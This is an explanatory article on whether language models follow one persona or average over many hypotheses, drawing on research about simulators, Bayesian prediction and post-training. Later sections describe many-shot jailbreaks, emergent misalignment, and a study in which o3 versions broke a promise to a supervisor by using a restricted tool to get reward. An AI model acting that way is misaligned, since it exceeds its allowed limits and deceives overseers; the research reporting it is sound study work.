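# Do Language Models Sample One Hypothesis or Average over Many?

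## Background: next-token prediction, personas and probabilities over hypotheses

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The text a model receives usually leaves open who or what produced it. The first lines of an interview might come from a real transcript or a parody, and the person answering might be an expert or someone bluffing. Each possible account of what is producing the text is a *hypothesis*. A *persona* is a hypothesis about a speaker's traits, beliefs and habits of speech.

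Researchers describe what happens to this uncertainty in two ways. On one view, each conversation follows a single hypothesis, as though the model had picked it at the start. On the other, every prediction averages over all the hypotheses that the text has not yet ruled out, and the model never picks one. Which view is right affects what to expect of a chatbot's character over a long conversation, and whether a false statement in its output can come from a settled intention to deceive.

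### Predicting a token and drawing one

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of building the vocabulary of tokens. An algorithm finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Most common words get their own token.

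Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities sum to one and form a conditional distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

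To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a marker that ends the sequence. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. Each drawn token becomes part of the model's input, just like the words of the prompt, so a token drawn by chance at one step becomes evidence at the next. As Baptista and colleagues note, autoregressive models have dominated the field for about five years, although diffusion models, which work on a whole sequence at once, are emerging as an alternative.

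*Temperature* is a setting that changes the probabilities used to draw the next token. The network gives each token a score (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 in the four-word example), and a standard function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program can first divide every score by the temperature. A temperature of one changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 the four probabilities are nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature zero is the limiting case, where the program always takes the most likely token and the same prompt therefore yields the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin report that such text tends to be generic and repetitive. Plain sampling at temperature one instead lets in some odd tokens, because each is improbable but there are so many of them that some get chosen.

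Temperature changes token probabilities after the network has computed them, so it can distort any estimate of a model's uncertainty based on its output. The arithmetic below assumes a temperature of one, but experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude Sonnet 5 ignore a temperature set by the user.

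### Base models and post-training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in real text. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If 30% of the documents that share a beginning continue one way and 70% another, the best probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Putting all the probability on the more common continuation would result in an enormous loss each time the other one appeared. Pretraining produces a *base model*.

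Further training turns a base model into an assistant, called a *post-trained model*. Jurafsky and Martin divide this training into two stages: instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses that people have usually marked as better and worse. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this later training mostly refines one persona, "the Assistant", out of the many characters that pretraining has taught the model to imitate. In their formal statement, pretraining yields a distribution over personas, and each training example raises the weight of those that would have given the trained response and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation still affect which version of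 the Assistant a user meets.

A stricter version of this idea treats all later training as conditioning, so the model remains a pure predictor that has only seen more evidence about the speaker. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user lets a coin toss decide between a harmless exercise about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued with "heads", the harmless outcome, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favored the harmless outcome across 50 variants, though nothing about a coin toss justifies this. The base model typically gave the two outcomes near-even odds. A post-trained model's probabilities may therefore not reflect what it would predict as a neutral observer, and the clearest statements of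 both views concern base models.

### The simulator and its characters

The vocabulary for separating a model from the characters in its text comes largely from "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compares a text predictor to the laws of physics, whereas earlier debate about advanced AI had mostly imagined agents with goals or oracles that answer questions. The laws of physics govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but the results are the students' own. Similarly, one model can continue the speech of both a liar and the detective who catches him without having the aims of either.

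Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) adopted these terms in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They define the *simulator* as the base model together with the loop that draws tokens from it and a suitable user interface, and a *simulacrum* as a character or process that exists only while the simulator runs. They hold that a simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, but that the simulator has none. They describe a conversation as a superposition of simulacra, a distribution over characters that narrows as the text grows. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, leave open whether a post-trained model might have some agency of its own outside any persona.

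*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* objects that the word "simulator" wrongly suggests the model runs one definite scene with one definite speaker, and proposes "predictor" instead. Its example is a news item that opens by reporting that the politician John McCain was seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The essay roughly estimates, from a few samples, that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 assigned about 90% probability to the item coming from the satirical paper The Onion. Many tokens later, the text may have settled which newspaper it came from while leaving the staff writer and publication date uncertain. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the simulator view replied that he had always meant a distribution over possible worlds that narrows as the text supplies detail, so on this point the two sides disagree more about the word than about the models.

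A prompt can leave open several hypotheses about the file or format it comes from, as well as about who wrote it. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat, the model did not write a poem. It closed the quotation and continued with several lines of file metadata, as if the request were a string stored in a programmer's notebook, which is a reasonable guess about where such a line might occur.

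Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, generated a synthetic encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. The encyclopedia had 10,000 articles of ten statements each, and every article had a single author. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without author labels. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy.

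The network had therefore learned to keep each article consistent with one author's beliefs without itself holding any particular author's beliefs. A network that picks one author and sticks to him would write coherent articles, but so would one that averages carefully over many authors, because each statement it samples changes the probabilities for the next. Andreas describes generation in the second way, with the model starting uncommitted to any set of beliefs and information about the speaker entering the text piece by piece. If the sampling loop happens to draw "sentient" after "The best evidence that rutabagas are", a plausible continuation has to suit an author who believes in sentient rutabagas, though nothing in the text implied such an author before that word.

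### Prior, likelihood, posterior and forecast

Probability theory supplies exact terms for this. Write *h* for a hypothesis. The *prior*, p(h), is its probability before the text comes into account. The *likelihood*, p(text | h), is the probability that this hypothesis would have produced the text. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for every hypothesis and rescales the products so that they sum to one, which gives the *posterior*:

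p(h | text) = p(text | h) p(h) / p(text)

The *posterior predictive* is the forecast of the next token that takes all the hypotheses into account:

p(next | text) = Σₕ p(next | h, text) p(h | text)

The posterior predictive distribution is the sum of the hypotheses' forecasts, each multiplied by that hypothesis's posterior probability. The sum is almost the same as a single hypothesis's forecast when that hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability, but when several hypotheses are still plausible, each contributes.

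In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) wrote a language model's prediction in this form, with hidden "concepts" as the hypotheses. In one of their examples, the prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave "Polish" the highest probability. The examples favour a hypothesis about the task, that names go with nationalities, rather than one about a speaker. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, a theoretical paper from 2026, likewise models each document as generated by first drawing a hidden context and then drawing the tokens given that context.

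The formula gives the probability that an ideal predictor assigns to each next token. It does not specify how a network computes that probability, and real networks only approximate the ideal. A model that predicts real text very well can still fail in generation, because pretraining always supplies genuine text as the context, whereas generation feeds the model its own output, including its errors. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* describes a model that assigns a probability of 1%, at every step, to a token that never occurs in real text. This barely raises the model's loss, but a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain the token with probability 0.99996. Since no training document contained that token, the training loss does not constrain what the model writes after it.

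### A careful and a careless character

For example, suppose a prompt introduces someone who is about to answer a series of questions, and two hypotheses about the speaker remain. The speaker is careful with probability 0.8 and careless with probability 0.2. A careful speaker answers each question correctly with probability 0.9, and a careless speaker does so with probability 0.3. Given the speaker's character, the answers are independent.

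The forecast for the first question is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The careful character contributes 0.72 of this, so a correct answer raises that character's posterior probability to 0.72 / 0.78, or 0.923. A wrong answer changes this probability more, because the careful character seldom gives one.

| Text so far | Careful | Careless | Forecast that the next answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
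| No answers yet | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.780 |
| One correct answer | 0.923 | 0.077 | 0.854 |
| One wrong answer | 0.364 | 0.636 | 0.518 |

People confuse three ways of producing the answers. *One-draw sampling* picks the careful or the careless character once, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and has that character answer every question. *Averaging* draws each answer from the posterior predictive, without picking a character, and updates the posterior before the next question. A *blended persona* is one intermediate character who has a 78% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the earlier answers were.

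The blend and the average are easy to confuse because both give 0.78 on the first question. On the second, the blend is still at 0.78, while the average has moved to 0.854 or 0.518, depending on the first answer. The blend doesn't move because a blended speaker has a fixed accuracy, so his earlier answers give no further information about who he is. One-draw sampling and averaging are much harder to tell apart, because under ideal conditions they produce the same texts with the same frequencies.

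A fourth procedure always follows the hypothesis that is currently most likely. It starts with the careful character in every conversation, so its first answer is right with probability 0.9, although the correct forecast is 0.78. The careless character should appear in a fifth of all conversations, but the procedure switches to it only if the careful character makes a mistake. One wrong answer at the start makes the careless character the more likely explanation, and the procedure's accuracy immediately drops from 90% to 30%.

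Following the most likely hypothesis also differs from setting the temperature to zero, which picks the most likely *token*. If every question has one right and one wrong answer, each a single token, a model that averages over the hypotheses at temperature zero always answers correctly, because the probability it gives the right answer starts at 0.78, above one half, and only rises. Neither hypothesis describes a speaker who is always right.

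## The case that models average over hypotheses

Supporters of this view argue from the network's output probabilities. They say that if the text so far could have come from several speakers, probabilities that take all of them into account will be better than probabilities based on only one.

### Many possible authors behind one text

In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a "simulation" is "a distribution over processes that generated the text". The process includes everything that affected the wording, such as the writer, the newspaper and the date. The opening of his John McCain example points strongly to The Onion but contains almost nothing to identify the staff writer. Greenblatt doubts that a network represents a separate probability for every possible writer, but he expects larger models to have implicit estimates for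 particular websites and for prolific writers with distinctive styles.

The writer's identity affects the forecast even when it is unknown. Suppose The Onion has ten equally likely writers, and one of them would continue with a certain phrase half the time, while each of the others would do so 1% of the time. The averaged forecast for the phrase is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, or about 6%, which matches none of the ten writers. A model that simulated one writer would assign the phrase either 50% or 1%, and both are poor forecasts for someone who cannot tell the writers apart. If the phrase then appears, the probability that the text is by the writer who favors it rises from 10% to about 85%.

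The pseudonymous writer gwern makes a similar case by distinguishing a prediction from a response. In his account, a base model only predicts the next response, dividing its probability among the things that all the plausible speakers might write. Picking one token from that prediction is a separate step outside the model. His example is the forum comment in which he makes this argument. A model reading it word by word might be unsure whether gwern or another commenter, eggsyntax, wrote it. Knowing the author helps predict the words, so the model estimates who it is and improves the estimate as it reads. If each of ten words were twice as likely to come from gwern as from eggsyntax, even odds would become 1,024 to 1 in gwern's favor.

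Gwern knows who he is when he writes, so the uncertainty about the author is only in the predictor. As he puts it, "The ambiguity is in the map, not the territory". A good predictor therefore predicts text from one consistent author, even though it has not yet identified him. It does not predict that he will turn into eggsyntax halfway through, or write vaguely so that both names remain possible. Each hypothesis in the average is a complete author with his own opinions and habits, not a blend of several.

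Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improvising performer, because they think the usual comparison to an actor who has studied a part in advance suggests too much commitment. They borrow the word "superposition" from quantum physics to describe an ordinary probability distribution over all possible simulacra. At any moment, only a tiny fraction of these have a probability much above zero.

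Drawing a token settles which token comes next but usually leaves many characters possible, though those that would seldom have used that token become less probable. The authors illustrate this with twenty questions, in which they expect a model to answer consistently without ever having chosen an object. They use superposition to describe a chatbot's behavior and take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly. They also find it useful to describe a chatbot more simply as playing a single character, and recommend moving freely between the two descriptions.

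### Why the training loss favors the average

The main argument for averaging comes from pretraining. The training program computes the loss from the probability the network gave the document's actual next token. It then adds that token to the context, even if the network favored a different one, and moves to the next position. It never samples a token from the network's probabilities.

The loss therefore scores the whole predicted distribution, before any sampling. Basing that distribution on a single guessed speaker would not lower the loss, because the document is already written and the guess cannot change who wrote it.

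The example of the careful and careless characters shows how much such a choice adds to the loss. The averaged forecast that the first answer is correct is 0.78. Another forecaster draws the careful character with probability 0.8 or the careless one with probability 0.2, and reports that character's figure, 0.9 or 0.3 respectively. The draw is independent of the actual speaker. The table gives the losses in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

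| First answer | Probability | Loss of the averaged forecast | Mean loss of the forecast from one drawn character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| Wrong | 0.22 | 1.514 | 1.913 |
| Expected loss | | 0.527 | 0.675 |

The averaged forecast does better whichever answer comes. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the negative logarithm is a convex function: its curve bends upward. For such a function, the value at an average is never greater than the average of the values. For any next token *x*,

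−log Σₕ p(h | text) p(x | h, text) ≤ Σₕ p(h | text) [−log p(x | h, text)]

The left side is the loss of the averaged forecast, and the right side is the mean loss of a forecast from one drawn hypothesis. The two are equal only if every hypothesis that still has some probability gives *x* the same chance. In the example, drawing the careful character instead of averaging lowers the loss from 0.248 to 0.105 when the answer is correct, but raises it from 1.514 to 2.303 when the answer is wrong.

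Jensen's inequality only shows that averaging beats drawing at random. A forecaster could also use the careful character's 0.9 every time, which gives an expected loss of 0.589. That is better than drawing, though still worse than 0.527. In fact no forecast can do better than the average, as Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They consider a network trained on sequences from many different sources, each of which is a hypothesis. Its expected loss is an average over the hypotheses and over the texts that each would produce. Adding up the hypotheses first leaves only the overall probability of each text, P(text) = Σₕ p(h) p(text | h), and the expected loss of a forecaster π becomes

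−Σ P(text) log π(text)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. This is smallest when π equals P, and P taken one token at a time is the posterior predictive. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write the extra loss of any other forecaster as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and π, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero only when they are identical.

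Ortega and colleagues point out that the formula for P produces a forecast that adapts, because the weights of the hypotheses change with each token, even though the formula looks like a fixed average. In the example, the averaging forecaster's expected loss falls from 0.527 on the first answer to 0.477 on the second. The expected loss of a blended persona, which always forecasts 0.78, stays at 0.527.

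The gap widens over a longer conversation. A forecaster who knew the speaker's character would have an expected loss of 0.382 per answer. One who draws a character at the start and keeps it has an expected loss of 0.675 per answer, because in 32% of conversations he draws the wrong one and never corrects the mistake. The averaging forecaster's total extra loss from not knowing the character is limited, however long the conversation gets. In the mixture formula in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), the probability of a text is a sum over hypotheses, so it is at least as large as the term for the true hypothesis alone. The total extra loss is therefore at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability. This is 0.223 nats if the speaker is careful and 1.609 if he is careless, or 0.500 on average. The expected extra loss of the forecaster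 who keeps one draw exceeds that average within two answers.

All of this concerns the network's output probabilities. The averaged forecast can have a lower loss without readers of the finished text noticing any difference.

### Replies from defenders of the simulator view

Greenblatt agreed with the defender who said he had always meant a distribution that narrows. He called this the correct reading of the original essay and said his complaint was about how people typically use the word "simulation". The essay supports this reading. In "Simulators", janus wrote that the beginning of a training text usually falls far short of determining the real process behind it, and that logarithmic loss favors a probabilistic output whenever the text leaves the next token uncertain. Janus also described simulations that stay only partly specified, with details appearing as the text requires them.

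The commenter LawrenceC mostly agreed with Greenblatt but thought that "predictor" can hide the distinction between the model and its characters, which may lead people to ask whether GPT is an agent that just wants to minimize its prediction error. Charlie Steiner thought the main danger of "simulator" was that it makes people imagine a simulation of physical reality, when it is usually better to think of the text itself as evolving. Another commenter, evhub, had worked on "Conditioning Predictive Models", a series of posts that used "predictor" for much the same reasons as Greenblatt, and he regarded the dispute as mainly one of terminology.

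None of these replies supports the idea that a base model picks one character and simulates it, and a distribution that narrows with the evidence is what averaging describes.

Narrowing also limits what a prompt can do. Genewein and colleagues showed this with small networks trained on flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In theory, a long enough prompt of flips can make an ideal predictor nearly optimal for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt can do the same for an even mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, because every flip is evidence about the bias, and the posterior ends up with a single peak. Optimized input vectors that correspond to no real token also failed on the mixture, but further training of the network's weights succeeded. A language model's hypotheses are far more varied than coin biases, so a prompt may sometimes be able to keep two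 characters about equally likely.

### How far the argument reaches

Even for pretraining, the result assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the best forecast and that training finds it. Genewein and colleagues list limited data, limited capacity, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar inputs as reasons why a large model might fall short of this forecast. They cite earlier experiments in which small networks reached the optimum, and expect language models to approach it as they improve. Greenblatt is more skeptical of reasoning from the ideal case. He thinks a system extremely close to the lowest possible loss would be so powerful that the world would have changed radically before anyone built it. He also objects that a low loss does not guarantee realistic text when a model continues its own output.

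Instruction tuning normally uses the same logarithmic loss on example responses, so the argument also applies there, with the examples in place of the original documents. Jozdien (2022), in *Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, uses this reasoning to explain a change in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When asked whether bugs are real, the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 often gave evasive answers with high confidence, unlike the original davinci model. According to Jozdien, the fine-tuning examples act as evidence for a world in which polite, noncommittal text is much more common. Because the examples carry so much weight, they also concentrate the model's probability on fewer possible worlds. The model would still be averaging, but over fewer hypotheses.

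The argument for averaging does not hold under reinforcement learning. The training program draws whole responses from the model, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The expected reward is the sum, over all responses, of each response's probability times its score. This sum contains no logarithm, so Jensen's inequality gives averaging no advantage. If the grader gives one point for each correct answer, a model that answers correctly with probability 0.78 scores 0.78 points on average, while a model that always answers correctly scores 1. Training therefore favors the second model, even though 0.78 accurately reflects the uncertainty about the speaker. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which can preserve some of its spread across responses.

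One commenter on *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* concluded that the numbers a fine-tuned model assigns to tokens are no longer probabilities of text, and may instead measure something like how good each token is by the fine-tuning's standards. In 2022, when reinforcement learning was a much smaller part of training than it is now, Jozdien tentatively expected it to behave much like ordinary fine-tuning for a long time, but allowed that strong enough reinforcement learning might turn a predictor into something that pursues goals.

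*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tested how much of the predictor remains after post-training. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 synthetic documents. In one version, the documents described Qwen3 as falsely believing that lipoic acid is not a cofactor for a certain enzyme. A model that forecasts what Qwen3 would say should repeat the error when its instructions identify it as Qwen3, but not when they identify it as Claude. A model that has Qwen3's values and uses everything the network has learned should give the correct fact in both cases.

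The model did repeat the error more often as Qwen3. The effect was much weaker when the false belief could harm a user, such as the belief that the toxic compound nickel carbonyl forms only at high temperatures. The effect disappeared when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. They also taught the model facts about 2025, along with the statement that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If the model predicted Qwen3's behavior accurately, it would refuse to answer questions about those facts. It refused 5% of the time when told it was Qwen3 and 17% when asked to role-play Qwen3, compared with 2% when told it was Claude.

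The researchers concluded that the model behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3. Even the predictor-like behavior may have another cause, since the model might treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a role. The experiment also gave Qwen3 one definite set of beliefs, so it could not show whether the model averages over several possible versions of its persona.

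## The case that each conversation follows one hypothesis

A chatbot that starts a conversation as a patient tutor is usually still acting as a tutor twenty messages later. A natural explanation is that the model settled on the tutor at the start, and some writers describe models in almost these words. A more careful argument is that the model does average over many hypotheses, but one of them soon makes up almost all of the average.

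### A character drawn for each run

Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2024) come closest to saying literally that each conversation follows one hypothesis, in *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models*. They describe a language model as a simulator that took in countless simulacra during pretraining and, at each simulation, "kind of randomly selects" which of them to display. In their sense, a simulacrum includes a writing style, a language and a life story. A role prompt makes the model favor simulacra that suit the task.

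Njifenjou and colleagues wrote role prompts for Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and had people talk to it in French. Raters scored its humanness on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.40 with a detailed role prompt and 2.74 with a simpler one. Both views predict this improvement, because a description of the speaker makes suitable characters more probable whether the model then draws one or averages over them. The experiments therefore did not test whether the model selects one character. Njifenjou and colleagues also allow that a model can display several simulacra, or simulated characters, at once, and they take their vocabulary from Shanahan and colleagues, who deny that a model commits to one character in advance.

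Shanahan and colleagues also allow a simpler description, in which a chatbot plays one part and no random draw is needed. A chat application puts a hidden script before the user's first message, typically a short description of an assistant followed by some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is a reply from someone who fits the description, so one can say that the chatbot plays that part. But the description is brief, and the conversation can extend or override it until the chatbot is playing a different part.

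### How evidence concentrates on one hypothesis

An average over the careful and careless characters can quickly come to resemble a single hypothesis. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of the careful character, and each correct answer triples them because he is three times as likely to give one (0.9 against 0.3). After five correct answers, the odds are 4 × 3⁵ = 972 to 1. The averaged forecast that the sixth answer will be correct is then 0.8994, compared with 0.9 for the careful character alone. Detecting that difference by counting correct sixth answers would take about a million such conversations.

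The posterior also concentrates when some answers are wrong. A wrong answer divides the odds in favor of the careful character by 7, because the careless character is seven times as likely to give one. After nine right answers out of ten, the typical result for a careful speaker, the odds are about 11,000 to 1 in favor of the careful character. After three out of ten, which is typical for a careless speaker, they are about 7,600 to 1 against. Ordinary conversation also carries evidence in its spelling, tone and word choice, so the posterior may concentrate well before the tenth message.

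The case is stronger because most training texts had one author, who knew who was writing. As in gwern's example, a good predictor therefore gives little probability to a speaker turning into someone else halfway through. This explains why generated text tends to read like one person's work, but it does not show that the network picked a person, because its input never included the author's knowledge of who was writing.

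Concentration also differs from commitment because later answers can reverse it. If four wrong answers follow the five correct ones, the odds shift from 972 to 1 in favor of the careful character to about 2.5 to 1 against him. A model that had committed to him would still answer correctly 90% of the time.

Evidence can only distinguish hypotheses that make different predictions. Suppose one in a hundred careful speakers is always wrong about medicine but otherwise answers like the rest. After a thousand answers on other subjects, these speakers still have one percent of the weight given to careful speakers. The average then concentrates on a group of characters who agree on every question asked so far but may disagree on the next.

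### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah apply similar reasoning to training. They say that most of the narrowing happens in post-training, before any conversation begins, and that the traits of the resulting Assistant largely determine what a chatbot does. They recommend predicting the chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

Proponents of this view cite evidence from narrow training. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The bird names don't mention states, but a person who uses them probably lives in that century. The context of a training example matters for the same reason. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment, but not if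 the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is not evidence of bad character.

*The Persona Selection Model* also draws on studies of networks' internal activity. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. Features found in a base model usually still work in the post-trained version. Some are active when people in the pretraining texts are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers activate these features artificially, the Assistant behaves in the same way. *The Assistant Axis* also describes a direction in the network's activity that tracks how much a model is acting as its default Assistant.

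The network therefore seems to represent the Assistant with much the same concepts as other characters. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overcount them. Studies have also found features specific to post-trained models, under 1% of the total in one setting, often connected with refusals or the chat format. Whatever the proportion of shared features, it is weak evidence about how many characters the network represents at once. A sarcasm feature could be active because the model has settled on a sarcastic speaker or because a sarcastic speaker is one of several it still treats as possible.

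### One Assistant or a distribution

The theory's wording supports both views. In their summary, Marks and colleagues refer to "a particular such Assistant persona" and compare it to a character in a story. But their formal statement leaves a distribution over personas, and they explicitly reject the reading that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts.

*The Persona Selection Model* says that chance and context affect "the Assistant persona simulated during a given rollout", where a rollout is one run of the model. This could mean that each run has one persona drawn from the distribution, as in one-draw sampling, or it could equally describe an average that narrows as the run proceeds. The formal statement of the theory fits both readings, so the theory is not evidence for one-draw sampling, although people often cite it as if the Assistant were one fixed character.

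Marks and colleagues need a distribution over Assistants to explain many-shot jailbreaks. In this attack, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model then complies with a new one. Marks and colleagues interpret the examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Suppose that such an Assistant starts with odds of one to a million, and that each example is three times as likely to come from it as from the usual one. Thirteen examples multiply its odds by about 1.6 million and make it the more likely of the two. If post-training had removed every Assistant but the usual one, the examples could not have this effect. However, the attack is not evidence for averaging over one-draw sampling, because a model that draws a persona after reading the prompt would probably draw the compliant one too.

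### Does post-training narrow or blend?

Post-training could leave one character with nearly all the probability, or it could build a blended persona that never existed in the pretraining texts. When the model learns by imitating examples, the result depends largely on how developers assemble those examples. Suppose that 80% of the writers they hire are careful and 20% are careless. If one writer produces all the replies in a conversation, early replies are evidence about later ones, and the model learns an average that adapts to that evidence. If a different writer, chosen at random, produces each reply, earlier replies don't help predict later ones. The best forecast is then 0.78 for every reply, which produces the blended persona.

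Reinforcement learning can narrow the distribution much as a conversation does. A simplified training program might sample answers, keep the correct ones, and train the model to produce answers in the same proportions as those it kept. Of all the sampled answers, 72% are correct and come from the careful character, while 6% are correct and come from the careless one. The careful character therefore wrote 0.72 / 0.78, or 92.3%, of the kept answers. This equals his posterior probability after one correct answer in a conversation, and five rounds of training bring the odds to the same 972 to 1.

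The calculation assumes that training changes only how often each character appears, but real training can also change the characters themselves. For example, Marks and colleagues note that Claude calls software tools using a special syntax that no character in the pretraining texts knew. They explain this as the model learning a new fact about the Assistant. That is reasonable, but it means that training partly creates the Assistant as well as selecting it from existing characters.

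Models sometimes contradict themselves within a single response. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its written reasoning that the statement was correct, began its answer with "No", and then apologized and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was combining two expectations about the Assistant, that it answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions and that it is knowledgeable. The response looks most like a poor blend of the two. A single coherent character would be unlikely to answer this way, and an ideal average over coherent characters would not either, because after producing "No" it should give more weight to characters who stand by that answer.

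Training may also have different outcomes in different contexts. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how post-training improves reasoning, found that reinforcement learning can match different problems to different strategies found in the pretraining data, whereas earlier work had mostly described convergence on one strategy. If the same is true of characters, training could produce one character for customer service and another for difficult programming tasks.

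### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behavior comes from the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. Between these extremes, post-training might add a router, a simple mechanism that chooses among personas. If a company trained a chatbot to maximize engagement, the router might try one persona after another until the user responded. The conversation would then follow several characters in turn, and the system would pursue engagement although none of them had that goal.

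There are two arguments for expecting the Assistant to explain most behavior. The first is that post-training may mainly draw out abilities the base model already has. The second is that adapting an existing character is an easier way to fit the training data than building a new agent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the first. It tracked internal features during training and found small, gradual changes, concentrated in features for formatting in the network's late layers. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from training. That figure measures gains on tasks, though, and a small internal change could still greatly affect whose approval a model seeks.

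However, networks with no pretraining, and so no characters to draw on, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training could create goals that belong to no persona. They had not noticed their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

### Reward-seeking

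The most direct test of this worry concerns the grader that scores a model's output during training. A model is *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that when the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developers' intentions. Each such episode multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by one, so no number of episodes can distinguish them.

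The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, separated them by changing the models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. The difference in behavior between the copies measures how far the model sides with the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the team, explains that a single copy would not be enough because documents about a behavior can make it more common simply by drawing attention to it.

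They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding tasks, the models also increasingly chose what the grader rewarded, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

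The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the pseudonymous researcher vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so they were not the assistant that people used.

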